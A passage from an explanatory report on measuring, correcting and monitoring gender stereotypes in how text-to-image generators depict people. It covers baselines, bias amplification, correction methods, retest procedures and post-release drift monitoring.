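| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168, inconclusive | 0.041 to 0.142, inconclusive |

The lawyers looked mostly masculine and the librarians mostly feminine. The audit does not support calling the generator "close to balanced" for scientists, though an ordinary report might have done so. If the estimated gap stayed the same, establishing a violation without StayFair would take nearly 8,000 images per scale, and establishing fairness with it would take about 35,000.

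The interval covers only sampling error. To save time, Rahman and colleagues drew their 1,000 samples from a faster model trained to imitate how Stable Diffusion's scores develop. For the scientist prompt, the typical difference between the two models' scores was between 0.04 and 0.09, nearly as large as the tolerance, so a narrower interval wouldn't settle the question. The scores came from CLIP, and the prompt asked for goggles, so an average near 0.5 could mean an even mix of women and men or many faces that CLIP couldn't read.

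The same rule could work for depiction bias if the difference between a woman and a man replaced the masculine score and zero replaced 0.5. For a yes-or-no cue, that difference runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of the masculine score, so the same margin of error would require four times as many pairs. Guidance also affects depiction. When Chakraborty and colleagues doubled FLUX.1-dev's guidance from 2.5 to 5, the effect size for posture and activity rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Audit results at one guidance setting may therefore not hold at another.

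### Compared with what?

Rahman and colleagues measured the distance from an even split, but using a different baseline could change the conclusion. About 2.9% of American electricians are women. If women make up 10% of the electricians a generator depicts, their share is 40 percentage points below an even split but about 7 points above their share of the real workforce.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of earlier audits, uses the term "target fairness" for matching real-world statistics. This approach makes sense for a textbook about today's workforce, and it was the most popular choice when Sim and colleagues asked people what they wanted. But the statistics differ between countries, and matching them also reproduces whatever discrimination shaped them. They are of little use for depiction bias, because labour statistics don't cover details such as how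 often women chefs look up from their work. Age is a partial exception, since an auditor could compare the apparent ages of women and men in a job with real age data.

Using equal depiction as the baseline avoids the need for such data. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) defends a 50:50 baseline for a similar problem, arguing that no objective distribution of emotions by gender exists. The paper presents the baseline as a way of measuring, not a claim about how women and men behave. Equal depiction is a reasonable starting point for two people doing the same job, though it would wrongly flag real differences, such as separate uniforms for women and men.

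Members of the depicted groups can judge things that neither standard covers, such as whether a picture is demeaning. Participants in the user studies covered by the survey often described stereotyped images in such terms. Their judgements are harder to turn into a pass mark because members of the same group disagree. Rastogi and colleagues found a general agreement of only 0.24 among their raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

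The most defensible way to assess depiction bias is probably to measure how far the images are from equal depiction, then ask members of the group which differences matter. The auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results, because otherwise it would be easy to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

A fourth yardstick, the training data, answers a narrower question: did the generator make an existing imbalance worse? Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this for 62 occupations with

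amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* is the percentage in the training images. In their example, 25% of the training images of engineers show women, but only 10% of the generated ones do. The amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

That comparison is misleading because captions and prompts differ. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of images of female mechanics had captions that stated the gender, compared with 30% of images of male mechanics. A prompt for "an engineer" more closely resembles a caption that doesn't mention gender. Only 10% of the engineers in images with such captions were women, and the generator did not amplify that imbalance.

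Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison closer in several ways and averaged the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions used | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions that closely resemble the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

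Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from how the comparison was made. The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers kept only images that CLIP classified with at least 90% confidence, and a similar filter failed in tests by Lyu and colleagues. The researchers used their filter on both training and generated images, which may have cancelled some of the error.

The result changes the explanation for the bias but not what users see. People write short prompts, and when they ask for an engineer, they still get a woman only 10% of the time.

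### Difference, stereotype and harm

A statistically significant difference can be trivial. With about 9,800 images per group, an auditor can detect a gap of two percentage points, which hardly any user would notice. The size of the gap and its margin of error are more informative than the *p*-value.

A real difference isn't necessarily a stereotype. If women chefs stood to the left of the stove more often than men, the gap could be large and repeatable without matching any belief about women. There is stronger evidence of a stereotype when women pose while men work, because this difference recurs across jobs and generators and fits a pattern that Goffman described in advertisements. An auditor should also check that a result holds when the prompt is reworded. When Seshadri and colleagues asked for "a portrait photo of an attorney", most of the people were men, but "a photo of an attorney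 at work" produced mostly women.

Evidence of harm has to come from people. Experiments have shown some effects on viewers' beliefs, but nearly all of them varied who appeared rather than how they were portrayed. Rastogi and colleagues collected more direct evidence from a diverse group of raters, and their results suggest that existing safety checks are a poor substitute for such ratings. Of 450 images the researchers had selected as possible cases of bias, trained safety raters and two automatic classifiers all passed the same 307. All three had high false negative rates when measured against the diverse raters. But these images came from prompts that people had written to provoke harmful output, and many were much cruder than a picture of a woman chef smiling at the camera. No comparable ratings exist for that kind of picture, so an auditor who finds the pattern can report a stereotyped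 association but not yet a measured harm.

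## Checking that a correction removed the association

After a developer tries to correct a generator that shows men cooking and women posing, the auditor has to measure again. One improved score isn't enough to show that the association is gone, because the correction may balance the numbers of women and men but leave the women posing. It may also reverse the stereotype, change the person the user asked for, or move the association to a cue that the test doesn't cover. The best evidence on these failures comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who used their POSE audit to compare six corrections.

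### When the layout settles

To find when the images of a man and a woman diverge, Chakraborty and colleagues examined the network's prediction of the finished image at each step. In three of their four generators, the difference in layout reached 80% of its final size after 11 or 12% of the steps. PixArt-Σ took about 25%, which is outside the 10 to 20% they give as the overall figure.

The person's gender can also be set early. In another test, the generators used a prompt for one gender in the early steps and a prompt for the other gender in the rest. The final images kept 57 to 81% of the layout from the first prompt. In three generators, the second gender appeared in only 50 to 81% of the images, so a chef who started as a man often remained a man. In PixArt-Σ, where gender forms later, the second gender always appeared.

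A correction for posture has to act during the early steps of image generation, but if it follows only one gender's prompt in those steps, it may produce the wrong person.

### Averaging two predictions

The researchers' own correction, Early Attribute Marginalization, avoids choosing a gender at the start. For the first *K* steps, it replaces the network's prediction for the prompt with an average:

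*v* = ½ × [*v*(man working as a chef) + *v*(woman working as a chef)]

After that, it follows only the user's prompt. Averaging the predictions is roughly equivalent to multiplying each layout's probabilities under the two prompts. A layout that is very unlikely under either prompt gets little weight, so the early steps favour layouts that suit both a man and a woman.

The method needs no training and no list of cues, and it makes generation 8 to 20% slower. The main setting is *K*. If it is too small, the two images share too little of their layout, and if it is too large, the requested gender may not appear. Chakraborty and colleagues used a separate set of seeds to choose *K*, and their values ranged from 6 of 28 steps in FLUX.1-dev to 20 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

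### How six corrections compared

Three of the other corrections change the prompt. One adds a fairness instruction, and another starts with a neutral prompt, such as "a person working as a chef", and later switches to the requested gender. The third starts with one fixed gender and then switches. The remaining two corrections are BiasMap, which works only on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Fair Diffusion, which steers the image using chosen concepts.

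For comparison, the researchers edited images of men into images of women. Because this editing keeps the layout the same, each pair shows roughly the best result a correction could achieve.

The main measure is the share of the role-specific gap that a correction leaves in posture, gaze, activity, framing and objects:

gap left = (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … after the correction) / (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … before it)

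Each *g* is the difference between women and men for one cue, minus the difference with the reference prompt. The table gives the range across the generators, along with the effect size from the POSE stereotype score, where 0 means no overall difference:

| Correction | Effect size | Gap left | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 to 0.83 | 100% | 97 to 100% |
| Fairness instruction | 0.35 to 0.68 | 82 to 86% | 97 to 100% |
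| Neutral prompt first | 0.20 to 0.35 | 61 to 69% | 89 to 91% |
| One fixed gender first | 0.15 to 0.28 | 55 to 63% | 76 to 82% |
| BiasMap | 0.37 | 91% | 93% |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.02 to 0.39 | 71 to 129% | 95 to 99% |
| Averaging | 0.02 to 0.14 | 28 to 42% | 95 to 100% |
| Editing the man into a woman | 0.01 to 0.02 | 2 to 5% | 97 to 99% |

The fairness instruction removed only 14 to 18% of the gap, while averaging removed 58 to 72%. Starting with a neutral prompt or a fixed gender removed a moderate amount, but the images often no longer showed the person the user had asked for.

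An auditor could easily overlook that loss, because the effect sizes include only pairs in which both images show the requested gender. In another test on FLUX.1-dev, the researchers picked one gender for each seed and used that gender's prompt for the early steps. The effect size was 0.14, nearly as good as with averaging, but only 525 of 1,000 pairs still showed both a man and a woman, compared with 971 with averaging.

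Chakraborty and colleagues invented the averaging method and ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable. They did give Fair Diffusion an advantage by supplying it with cues that POSE had found. Labels from a second vision-language model also showed that averaging reduced the gaps in posture and activity in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but no people labelled the images.

### Reversed cues that cancel out

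On Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion had an almost perfect overall effect size of 0.02, but the role-specific gap grew to 129% of its original size, and the number of statistically significant gaps rose from 51 to 189. The method had overcorrected some cues until they reversed. In one pair of janitors, for example, the woman mopped while the man stood idle. Because the effect size takes direction into account, the reversed cues cancelled out the remaining stereotyped ones.

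Here is an invented example with two cues. Each figure is the share of women minus the share of men, in percentage points:

| | Before | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Empty hands | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Total with signs | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Total without signs | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Ignoring signs, correction A leaves 60 / 50 = 120% of the original gap, and B leaves 20%. A makes men pose much more often than women and leaves women empty-handed as often as before. These two gaps have opposite signs and cancel in the signed total, which makes A look perfect and B slightly biased.

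The same thing can happen when an auditor averages over jobs. For images of one person, Wan and Chang reported scores of 50 for one group of jobs and −30 for the other. These scores average 10, although their average absolute value is 40.

The auditor also needs the signs, because a total without them can't show whether the women or the men are posing. Chance alone would also produce a total above zero. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the 38% left after averaging was within the range expected from chance. On the other three generators, the remainder was 11 to 20 points above the typical chance result, so part of the original gap clearly remained.

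### Equal treatment with less work

A generator could also close the gap between women and men by making everyone pose instead of perform a task. Chakraborty and colleagues checked for this by comparing images from the same seed with and without averaging. The share of women performing a task rose by 3.4 to 10.2 points, depending on the generator, but the share of men fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points. In one pair of pilots, both posed.

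Whether this is a success depends on the developer's goal. The images are more equal, but a textbook publisher who wants to show people at work has gained less than the smaller gap suggests. An auditor should therefore report the shares for women and men as well as the difference between them.

The averages also hide failures in particular jobs. A clear gap in posture and activity remained in 28 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation. For hairdressers in PixArt-Σ, the effect size fell only from 0.63 to 0.58. For veterinarians in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the share of images showing the requested gender fell from 100% to 84%.

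### Associations that remain or move

Averaging has much less effect on details that form later. The overall gap in expression, clothing and jewellery fell by only 13 to 28%, and the age gap by 29 to 40%. Pairs in which only the woman smiled became less common, but women wore jewellery slightly more often than before in all four generators.

The correction also changed people in ways nobody had requested. Perceived skin tone changed in about half the pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Claude classified the gender of 21% of the women as unclear, up from 13%, although it never classified a woman as a man. Checking only for the requested gender would miss most of these changes.

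Corrections that change who appears in an image can move an association into the image's background. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) show this in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Two earlier debiasing methods made Stable Diffusion draw more Black and Indian men, but also gave some of them run-down houses. Counting only the men's races would have shown the improvement and missed the change in the houses.

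Their own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, picks a group at random for each image and changes mainly the region that contains the person. The researchers scored racial balance from 0 (even) to 1 (all one group), and separately measured how closely each corrected image resembled the original from the same seed:

| | Racial imbalance | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.60 | – |
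| Interpret Diffusion, an earlier method | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Separate scores make it easier to notice when a correction changes more than it should. But a similarity score doesn't show whether two images differ because the house looks poorer or because the tree is different, so the auditor still has to compare specific cues between groups. The racial labels also came from CLIP, which has been unreliable on race in some other tests.

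Side effects like these seem fairly common. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) corrected eight attributes, including gender, age, clothing, emotion and setting, one at a time for 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 29.4% of the comparisons, correcting one attribute made another less evenly distributed. That figure includes even tiny changes, so some of them are probably due to chance.

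### When the customer can't change the generator

The averaging method requires access to the network's predictions at every early step, which commercial services don't provide. It also may not suit generators that produce an image token by token. A developer could average the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, but if the generator starts from the top left corner, the first tokens may determine how the kitchen ceiling looks rather than the chef's pose. Nobody seems to have tested this.

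Published corrections for these newer systems deal almost entirely with who appears:

- *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) traces bias in the token-by-token model VILA-U mainly to its language model. Further training on demographically balanced synthetic images reduced the bias.
- Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, rewrote the standing instructions for the language models that interpret prompts in Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. This reduced demographic skew with almost no loss of accuracy, but it requires control over those instructions.
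- *KG-FairDiff* (2026) rewrites the user's prompt, so it also works with commercial models. Its results were mixed. For GPT-Image-1, one measure of gender bias improved from 0.05 to 0.01, while another worsened from 0.09 to 0.13.

Wan and Chang's correction comes closer to depiction because it concerns which person gets which role. In their FairCritic method, a vision-language model judges whether several images are biased and writes extra guidance for the next request. One round reduced DALL·E 3's stereotype score for pairs of occupations from 47 to 2. A customer could use the same loop for posture by asking the model whether women and men are shown working equally often, but this would need its own test.

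A customer can also describe the scene in detail and change only the word for the group. "A woman working as a chef, chopping onions and looking down at the board" leaves less to the generator's defaults than "a woman chef". This should work better than a general request for fairness, since Dai and colleagues found that rewriting helped much more when it targeted the specific stereotype. The service may still alter the customer's wording. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that DALL·E revised a prompt even when told not to.

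Another option is to generate one good image and ask the service to change only the person's gender. The comparison of corrections suggests that this can match the layouts closely, but editing has its own biases. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), a vision-language model rated how three editing models changed skin tone, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means no change and higher means lighter. The average ratings ranged from 3.5 to 3.7.

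For a small project, the simplest solution may be to generate extra images and choose a set in which women and men do similar things, though this corrects only the publication and leaves the generator unchanged.

### A short retest

The auditor should write down the cues, prompts and largest acceptable gap before seeing any corrected images. The retest then has six steps:

1. Generate matched pairs with and without the correction, using seeds that played no part in finding the bias or tuning the correction. Include the reference prompt. If the service has no usable seed, generate more images.
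2. Measure each target cue for women and men separately. Report both shares, the size and direction of the gap, and how much of it chance could explain.
3. Measure cues that the correction didn't target, such as age, smiling, clothing, jewellery, skin tone and background. Run an open-vocabulary audit on the new images as well, since the association may have moved to a cue that wasn't on the original list.
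4. Check that each image shows the requested person and job. Count failures for every occupation and group, and don't simply drop them.
5. Have people compare image quality without knowing which images are corrected. Check also that the images haven't all become alike.
6. Repeat the test with different wording and another format. In comics, Park and colleagues found captions that explicitly rejected a stereotype, and they warn that subtle visual cues can remain even so.

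A small retest can't show that a gap is gone. With 50 pairs, a cue that applies to about half the images, and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. If the auditor will tolerate a gap of at most 10 points, even a measured gap of zero would be inconclusive. The auditor would need about 100 pairs to support the claim that the correction worked for that occupation, and more if the measured gap were not exactly zero.

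## Monitoring a generator after release

Even a large retest shows only how a generator behaved on the day of the test. Most people use commercial image generators through a website or a programming interface, and the company running a generator can change it without changing its name. The resulting drift, a change over time in the output for the same prompts, could bring back a corrected stereotype or introduce a new one. An auditor therefore has to keep testing after release.

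### Why an audit expires

After release, a provider can replace the model or speed it up by having it take fewer steps. It can also change how its language model rewrites prompts or adjust the filters that decide which images users see. Several of these changes can happen at once. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, it introduced new models and faster generation, and it had also been retraining its safety filter.

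A filter can change an audit's figures even when the generator stays the same. Suppose a generator makes 100 images of women chefs, 60 posing and 40 working, and a new filter wrongly blocks 15 of the posing images. Of the 85 that remain, 53% show a woman posing, down from 60%, so the stereotype seems to have weakened. An auditor should therefore record refusals for each group as well as finished images.

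The best evidence on how quickly an audit can become outdated comes from language models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to read a startup pitch and decide how much to invest, changing only the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, with 248,400 requests in total.

A year after the original test, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and its biases had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Taken together, the nine measured effects changed more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest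 statistical test. The prompts were identical, so the cause was probably on OpenAI's side, though Facchini couldn't identify it.

The replacement models all favoured elite founders too, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the difference in amount fell to about €9,000. An auditor who tracked only the amount given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

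Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of six companies. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the company had promised six months and gave three. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

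These were all language models, so the figures say nothing about how fast image generators drift. But Google and OpenAI sell access to their image generators in much the same way, and a customer has just as little control over them. Facchini recommends four routines to organisations that rely on such models, and all four can be adapted to images:

1. Use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request.
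2. Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed version code as a reason to repeat the audit.
3. Measure more than one outcome, because a bias can move. An image auditor should track who appears and several cues for how they appear.
4. Keep an exact record of the test, including the prompts and scoring rules.

Image audits need an extra precaution because the annotator is often a commercial model that can drift too. If the share of women labelled as posing suddenly rises, the auditor can relabel last year's images with the new annotator. If their labels have also changed, at least part of the rise comes from the annotator.

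### Faster models with different defaults

Speeding up a generator is an especially easy change to overlook because the new images can look just as good. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 pairs of models, each with a slower original and a faster replacement. Most originals took about 30 steps to make an image, while most replacements took four.

They used prompts for 48 everyday objects, such as "a photo of a car", in four wordings. Each model made 64 images per prompt, or 12,288 in total. A vision-language model then sorted the main object into one of 11 colours, or marked the colour as unclear. For each prompt, the researchers calculated

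shift = ½ × (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|)

where each *a* is a colour's share of the original model's images and each *b* is its share of the replacement's. Here is an invented example:

| | Grey cars | Red cars | Blue cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Replacement | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The shift is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30, so 30% of the cars would have to change colour to restore the original mix.

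Chance alone also produces a shift, which averaged almost 0.20 in simulations with 64 images from each of two identical models. Yin and colleagues therefore estimated the noise floor by comparing random samples of the original model's own images, and subtracted it. The corrected figure worked well for ranking models but was still a poor test of whether a shift was real, with false alarms in 56% of simulations. For firmer conclusions, they used half of the images to identify which colours had become more or less common and the other half to measure by how much, which cut false alarms to about 5%.

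Colour changed the most, and the size of the change depended heavily on how the developers had sped up the model:

| Replacement | Colour | Background | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroFusion, four steps | 0.303 | 0.115 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.254 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.203 | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| SDXL LCM | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.008 |

The direction of the change also varied. SDXL Turbo drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones than its original, while FLUX.1-schnell did the opposite. People who labelled 1,000 images from six of the pairs ranked the replacements in nearly the same order as the software had.

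Ordinary quality scores did not detect these shifts because they are calculated one image at a time, and a red car can be as sharp and attractive as a grey one. Changes in five common measures of quality, prompt matching and variety each explained less than 5% of the differences in colour shift between objects. Entropy did much better, but it does not show which colours changed. In the invented example, both sets of cars have the same entropy because each has one colour at 60%, one at 30% and one at 10%.

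Speeding up a model can make it more biased, but doesn't always. Yin and colleagues included a small test on images of people, with 32 occupation prompts. SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, increased measured gender bias by 0.07 and had a skin-tone shift of 0.11. Two other fast versions of SDXL showed almost no change in gender bias, and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly reduced it.

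The test didn't cover pose or activity. Because a diffusion model largely settles the layout in its early steps, cutting 30 steps to four could plausibly change who is shown working and who is shown posing, but this is only a guess. *DefaultShift* also measures change, not fairness, so a replacement that kept every stereotype of the original would get a perfect score.

### Do newer generators stereotype less?

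In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) looked for longer trends by testing 103 downloadable models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They used each model to generate three images of each of 100 random objects. Their score combined how unevenly unrequested objects appeared, how much the objects in the image differed from those in the prompt, and how often the image failed to show the requested object.

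General-purpose models improved somewhat over the period, while models tuned for art and animation got worse. The researchers say this decline is partly intentional, since hobbyists often train such models to draw a particular character or style regardless of the prompt. The general-purpose models did not improve steadily. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored better than version 1.4, but SDXL, released between them, scored worse than both.

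The results from Vice and colleagues are weak evidence about stereotypes. Their scale counts an unrequested apple on a tree as bias, but probably wouldn't count a woman chef posing. On the POSE measure of depiction bias, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was worse than version 2.0. Vice and colleagues also tested each model only once and compared models by release date, so their results can't show whether any one service changed after release.

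### Checking that it is the same generator

A provider could also pass an audit with one generator and then quietly switch to a cheaper one. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) presents a method for detecting this from the images alone. It uses the faint, noise-like traces that a generator leaves in its images, which differ between models.

The provider gives the auditor access to the approved generator, and the auditor collects 100,000 images to train the software and 10,000 more to set the threshold. The software divides each image into small squares and suppresses the visible content, leaving mostly the generator's traces. It learns to reject slightly altered copies of the approved images, such as blurred or compressed versions, and its training uses no images from other generators. To test a new image, the software averages the scores of the most suspicious squares and raises an alarm if the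 result is above the threshold.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of approved images, the software had these detection rates for single images:

| Undeclared change | Images detected |
|---|---|
| A different family of generator | 99% |
| Another version of Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, heavily compressed | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, mildly compressed | 86 to 87% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 5 steps instead of 20 | 98% |
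| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 steps instead of 20 | 81% |

In an audit of 2,000 images, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 images even if the generator had not changed. When the false-alarm rate was limited to 0.1%, the software detected only 62% of single images from a different version of Stable Diffusion, but averaging the scores of five images raised the detection rate to 98%.

*FARE* can show an auditor that an old audit may no longer apply, but not whether the new generator is more biased. Yao and Juarez did not test it on a commercial service or against changes in prompt rewriting. A provider that changed only the prompt rewriting might well pass the check, because the same network would still leave the same traces in its images.

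An outsider could try something similar without the provider's help by buying 110,000 images, which would cost about $4,300 at $0.039 each. This could reveal a later change, but it couldn't show that the service was using the approved generator when the outsider bought them.

### Why filters miss the pattern

OpenAI's filter checks each request and each finished image separately against the company's rules, so it can't detect a stereotype that exists only across many acceptable images. Stricter rules wouldn't solve this. If a filter blocked every picture of a female chef posing, it would block harmless pictures that users wanted, while still allowing pictures of male chefs posing.

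A monitor needs a record of earlier images to detect a pattern. Cheng, Ruess and colleagues built such a monitor in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (2024), which counts the groups that appear across a sequence of images. For a subject such as successful business leaders, it requires women and men to each appear at least once in every β images. When a group is about to miss that requirement, the software adds words to the next user's prompt to make the group appear.

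The deadline limits how uneven the totals can become. With *k* groups and the same deadline for each, the largest possible difference between two groups' shares is

1 − *k* / β

With two groups and a deadline of ten images, the largest allowed gap between the groups' shares is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, so a split of 90% to 10% would still pass. A deadline of four images would allow a split of 75% to 25%.

Cheng and colleagues tried the monitor on the Chinese service GLM-4, which had drawn almost only white people when asked for overweight people. The pictures became visibly more varied. But the monitor counts only who appears, and it can change one user's picture to correct a pattern in other people's. For depiction bias, it would be safer to count how often women and men are shown working and send the totals to an auditor, without altering anyone's prompt.

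### Users as auditors

Automatic counts cover only the cues that someone has defined, so a monitoring programme also benefits from user reports. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where people can compare images from two prompts, report a problem and discuss it with others. On the report form, people describe what they noticed, whom it might harm and what a better result would look like, and say whether the problem concerns their own identity.

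In the main study, 45 university students tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 and wrote 164 reports. About three quarters of the reports compared different prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the images of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared beside noticeably higher-quality images of "Indian people". Other students found problems only when they looked back through their earlier prompts. The study had no group without the comparison tool, so it can't show how many of these problems people would have found anyway.

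Students who looked at more worked examples also reported more problems per prompt, with a correlation of 0.77. But keen students may have done more of both. Those who looked at many examples also often submitted close variations of them. Ten people who evaluate generative AI at technology companies reviewed the results, and all could imagine using side-by-side comparison in their own work with users.

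*MIRAGE* (Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed people images from several generators at once. They noticed details they had missed when looking at images from a single generator, but the study had only five participants.

People with relevant experience can find depiction bias that a general audit would miss. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Mack and others in which disabled people reviewed generated images and found that the images often showed disabled people as sad, lonely and inactive. Singh and colleagues used their own knowledge of Indian surnames to choose names for their caste audit. Reports like these help auditors decide what to test, but they don't show how common a bias is, because people report what strikes them and don't see a random sample.

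### A fixed panel and its cost

The core of a monitoring programme is a fixed panel, a set of prompts that the auditor repeats every month without changing a word. A reasonable panel has 20 occupations, with 50 images each of women and men:

20 × 2 × 50 = 2,000 images

Singh and colleagues paid $0.039 per image for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in December 2025. At that price, each monthly round costs $78, or $936 a year. Adding a reference prompt that names no job, with 50 images of women and 50 of men, costs less than $4 a month. DALL·E would have cost $0.08 per image, or $160 a round. Paying people to check labels and review results will probably cost far more than the images.

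With a panel of this size, an auditor can detect changes in the overall pattern, but not small changes in one occupation. For a cue that applies to about half the images, the average gap across all 20 occupations would have to change by about 6 to 9 points between two months for the auditor to detect it reliably. For a single occupation, the gap would have to change by around 30 points or more.

The auditor should save every image with the date, the requested model, any version the service reports, the settings, the rewritten prompt and the annotator's version. If the service allows seeds, generating a few images each day with the same prompts and seeds is a cheap way to spot changes before the next full round. A clear change in those images suggests that the provider has altered something.

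### Setting the alarm

Frequent testing creates false alarms. If an auditor runs one test a month at the 5% significance level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

This assumes the tests are independent. With three separate measures each month, such as working, looking at the camera and apparent age, it would be 84%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the year's tests. With 12 tests, each gets a threshold of about 0.42%, and the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to just under 5%. The auditor then needs about 75% more images to detect the same change with 80% power.

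Another option is to confirm each alarm with a new set of images. If both rounds use the 5% level and must show a gap in the same direction, the yearly chance of a confirmed false alarm is about 1.5%. But if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the chance that both detect it is only 64%.

A sequential test lets the auditor check the results as often as necessary. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) develops such tests for models that classify people or predict numbers, and the same idea can work for matched pairs of images. Suppose a correction has removed the difference between women and men chefs, and the auditor wants to know whether the difference returns. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and, for each pair in which only one person is working, bets 20% of the current money that it is the man. A correct bet multiplies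 the money by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8.

If the generator treats women and men alike, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches $20. If the generator shows 60% of men and 40% of women working, and the images are independent, reaching $20 would take about 100 pairs on average.

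During a long period without bias, the auditor would slowly lose money, and the test would then take longer to detect a later change. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the dollar into 12 parts, starting a new bet with one part each month, and raising the alarm when the total, including the unused parts, reaches $20. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%.

After an alarm, the auditor should generate a new round of images before anyone corrects the generator. If the new round shows a gap clearly above the limit the auditor set in advance, human reviewers should examine the case.

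### Looking beyond the fixed panel

A provider could tune a generator to do well on a fixed panel of prompts, even unintentionally. The auditor should keep some prompts secret and add a rotating panel with new prompts each month, which could cover other jobs, languages, names and scenes with two people. User reports and automated searches are good sources of ideas for these prompts. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) proposes using such a search to check whether a debiased generator still has significant bias. When a rotating prompt reveals a problem, the auditor should add that prompt to the fixed panel only if the problem appears again in new images.

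Neither panel shows what people ask for. A provider can find out by taking a small random sample of real requests, but those may contain names, health details or private photographs. The provider can remove such details, use only one request per person, and keep only the totals, not the original prompts or images. It can also add random noise to each total, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can tell from the total whether a particular person was in the sample. At a common setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 images, which hardly matters in a sample of 1,000. But each extra total reveals a little more about the people in the sample, so the provider should choose only a few cues.

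Real requests don't come in matched pairs, and people may ask for different kinds of images of women and men. If the auditor finds more posing in images of women, users may have asked for more portraits of women. The auditor would do better to turn common requests into general prompts, change only the group, and generate new pairs.

### Triggers, reviewers and someone to act

Monthly testing could miss a bad release for several weeks. The auditor should also start a new round whenever the provider announces a new model, a redirect, a faster version, or a change to prompt rewriting or filters. A sudden change in speed, refusals or image style, or a cluster of similar user reports, is also a good reason to start one.

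Reviewers from the affected groups should see large sets of images side by side and judge which differences matter. This work can be unpleasant, and Deng and colleagues chose students for their first study partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities. Reviewers should be paid and free to stop.

The programme also needs a named person who must respond to a confirmed problem by a fixed date. At a provider, this person should have the authority to delay a release, restore an earlier version or order a correction. At a publisher, they might switch to another service or choose pictures by hand. Without such a person, the monthly figures could show a stereotype for years without anyone acting on it.

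Providers and outsiders can do different parts of the work:

| Task | Provider | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Run fixed and rotating panels | Before and after release | After release |
| Sample real requests | Yes | Only if users share them |
| Record the exact version | Yes | Only what the service discloses |
| Test prompt rewriting and filters separately | Yes | Rarely |
| Compare competing services | Yes | Yes, and with less conflict of interest |
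| Correct the generator or restore an old version | Yes | No |

### What the law requires

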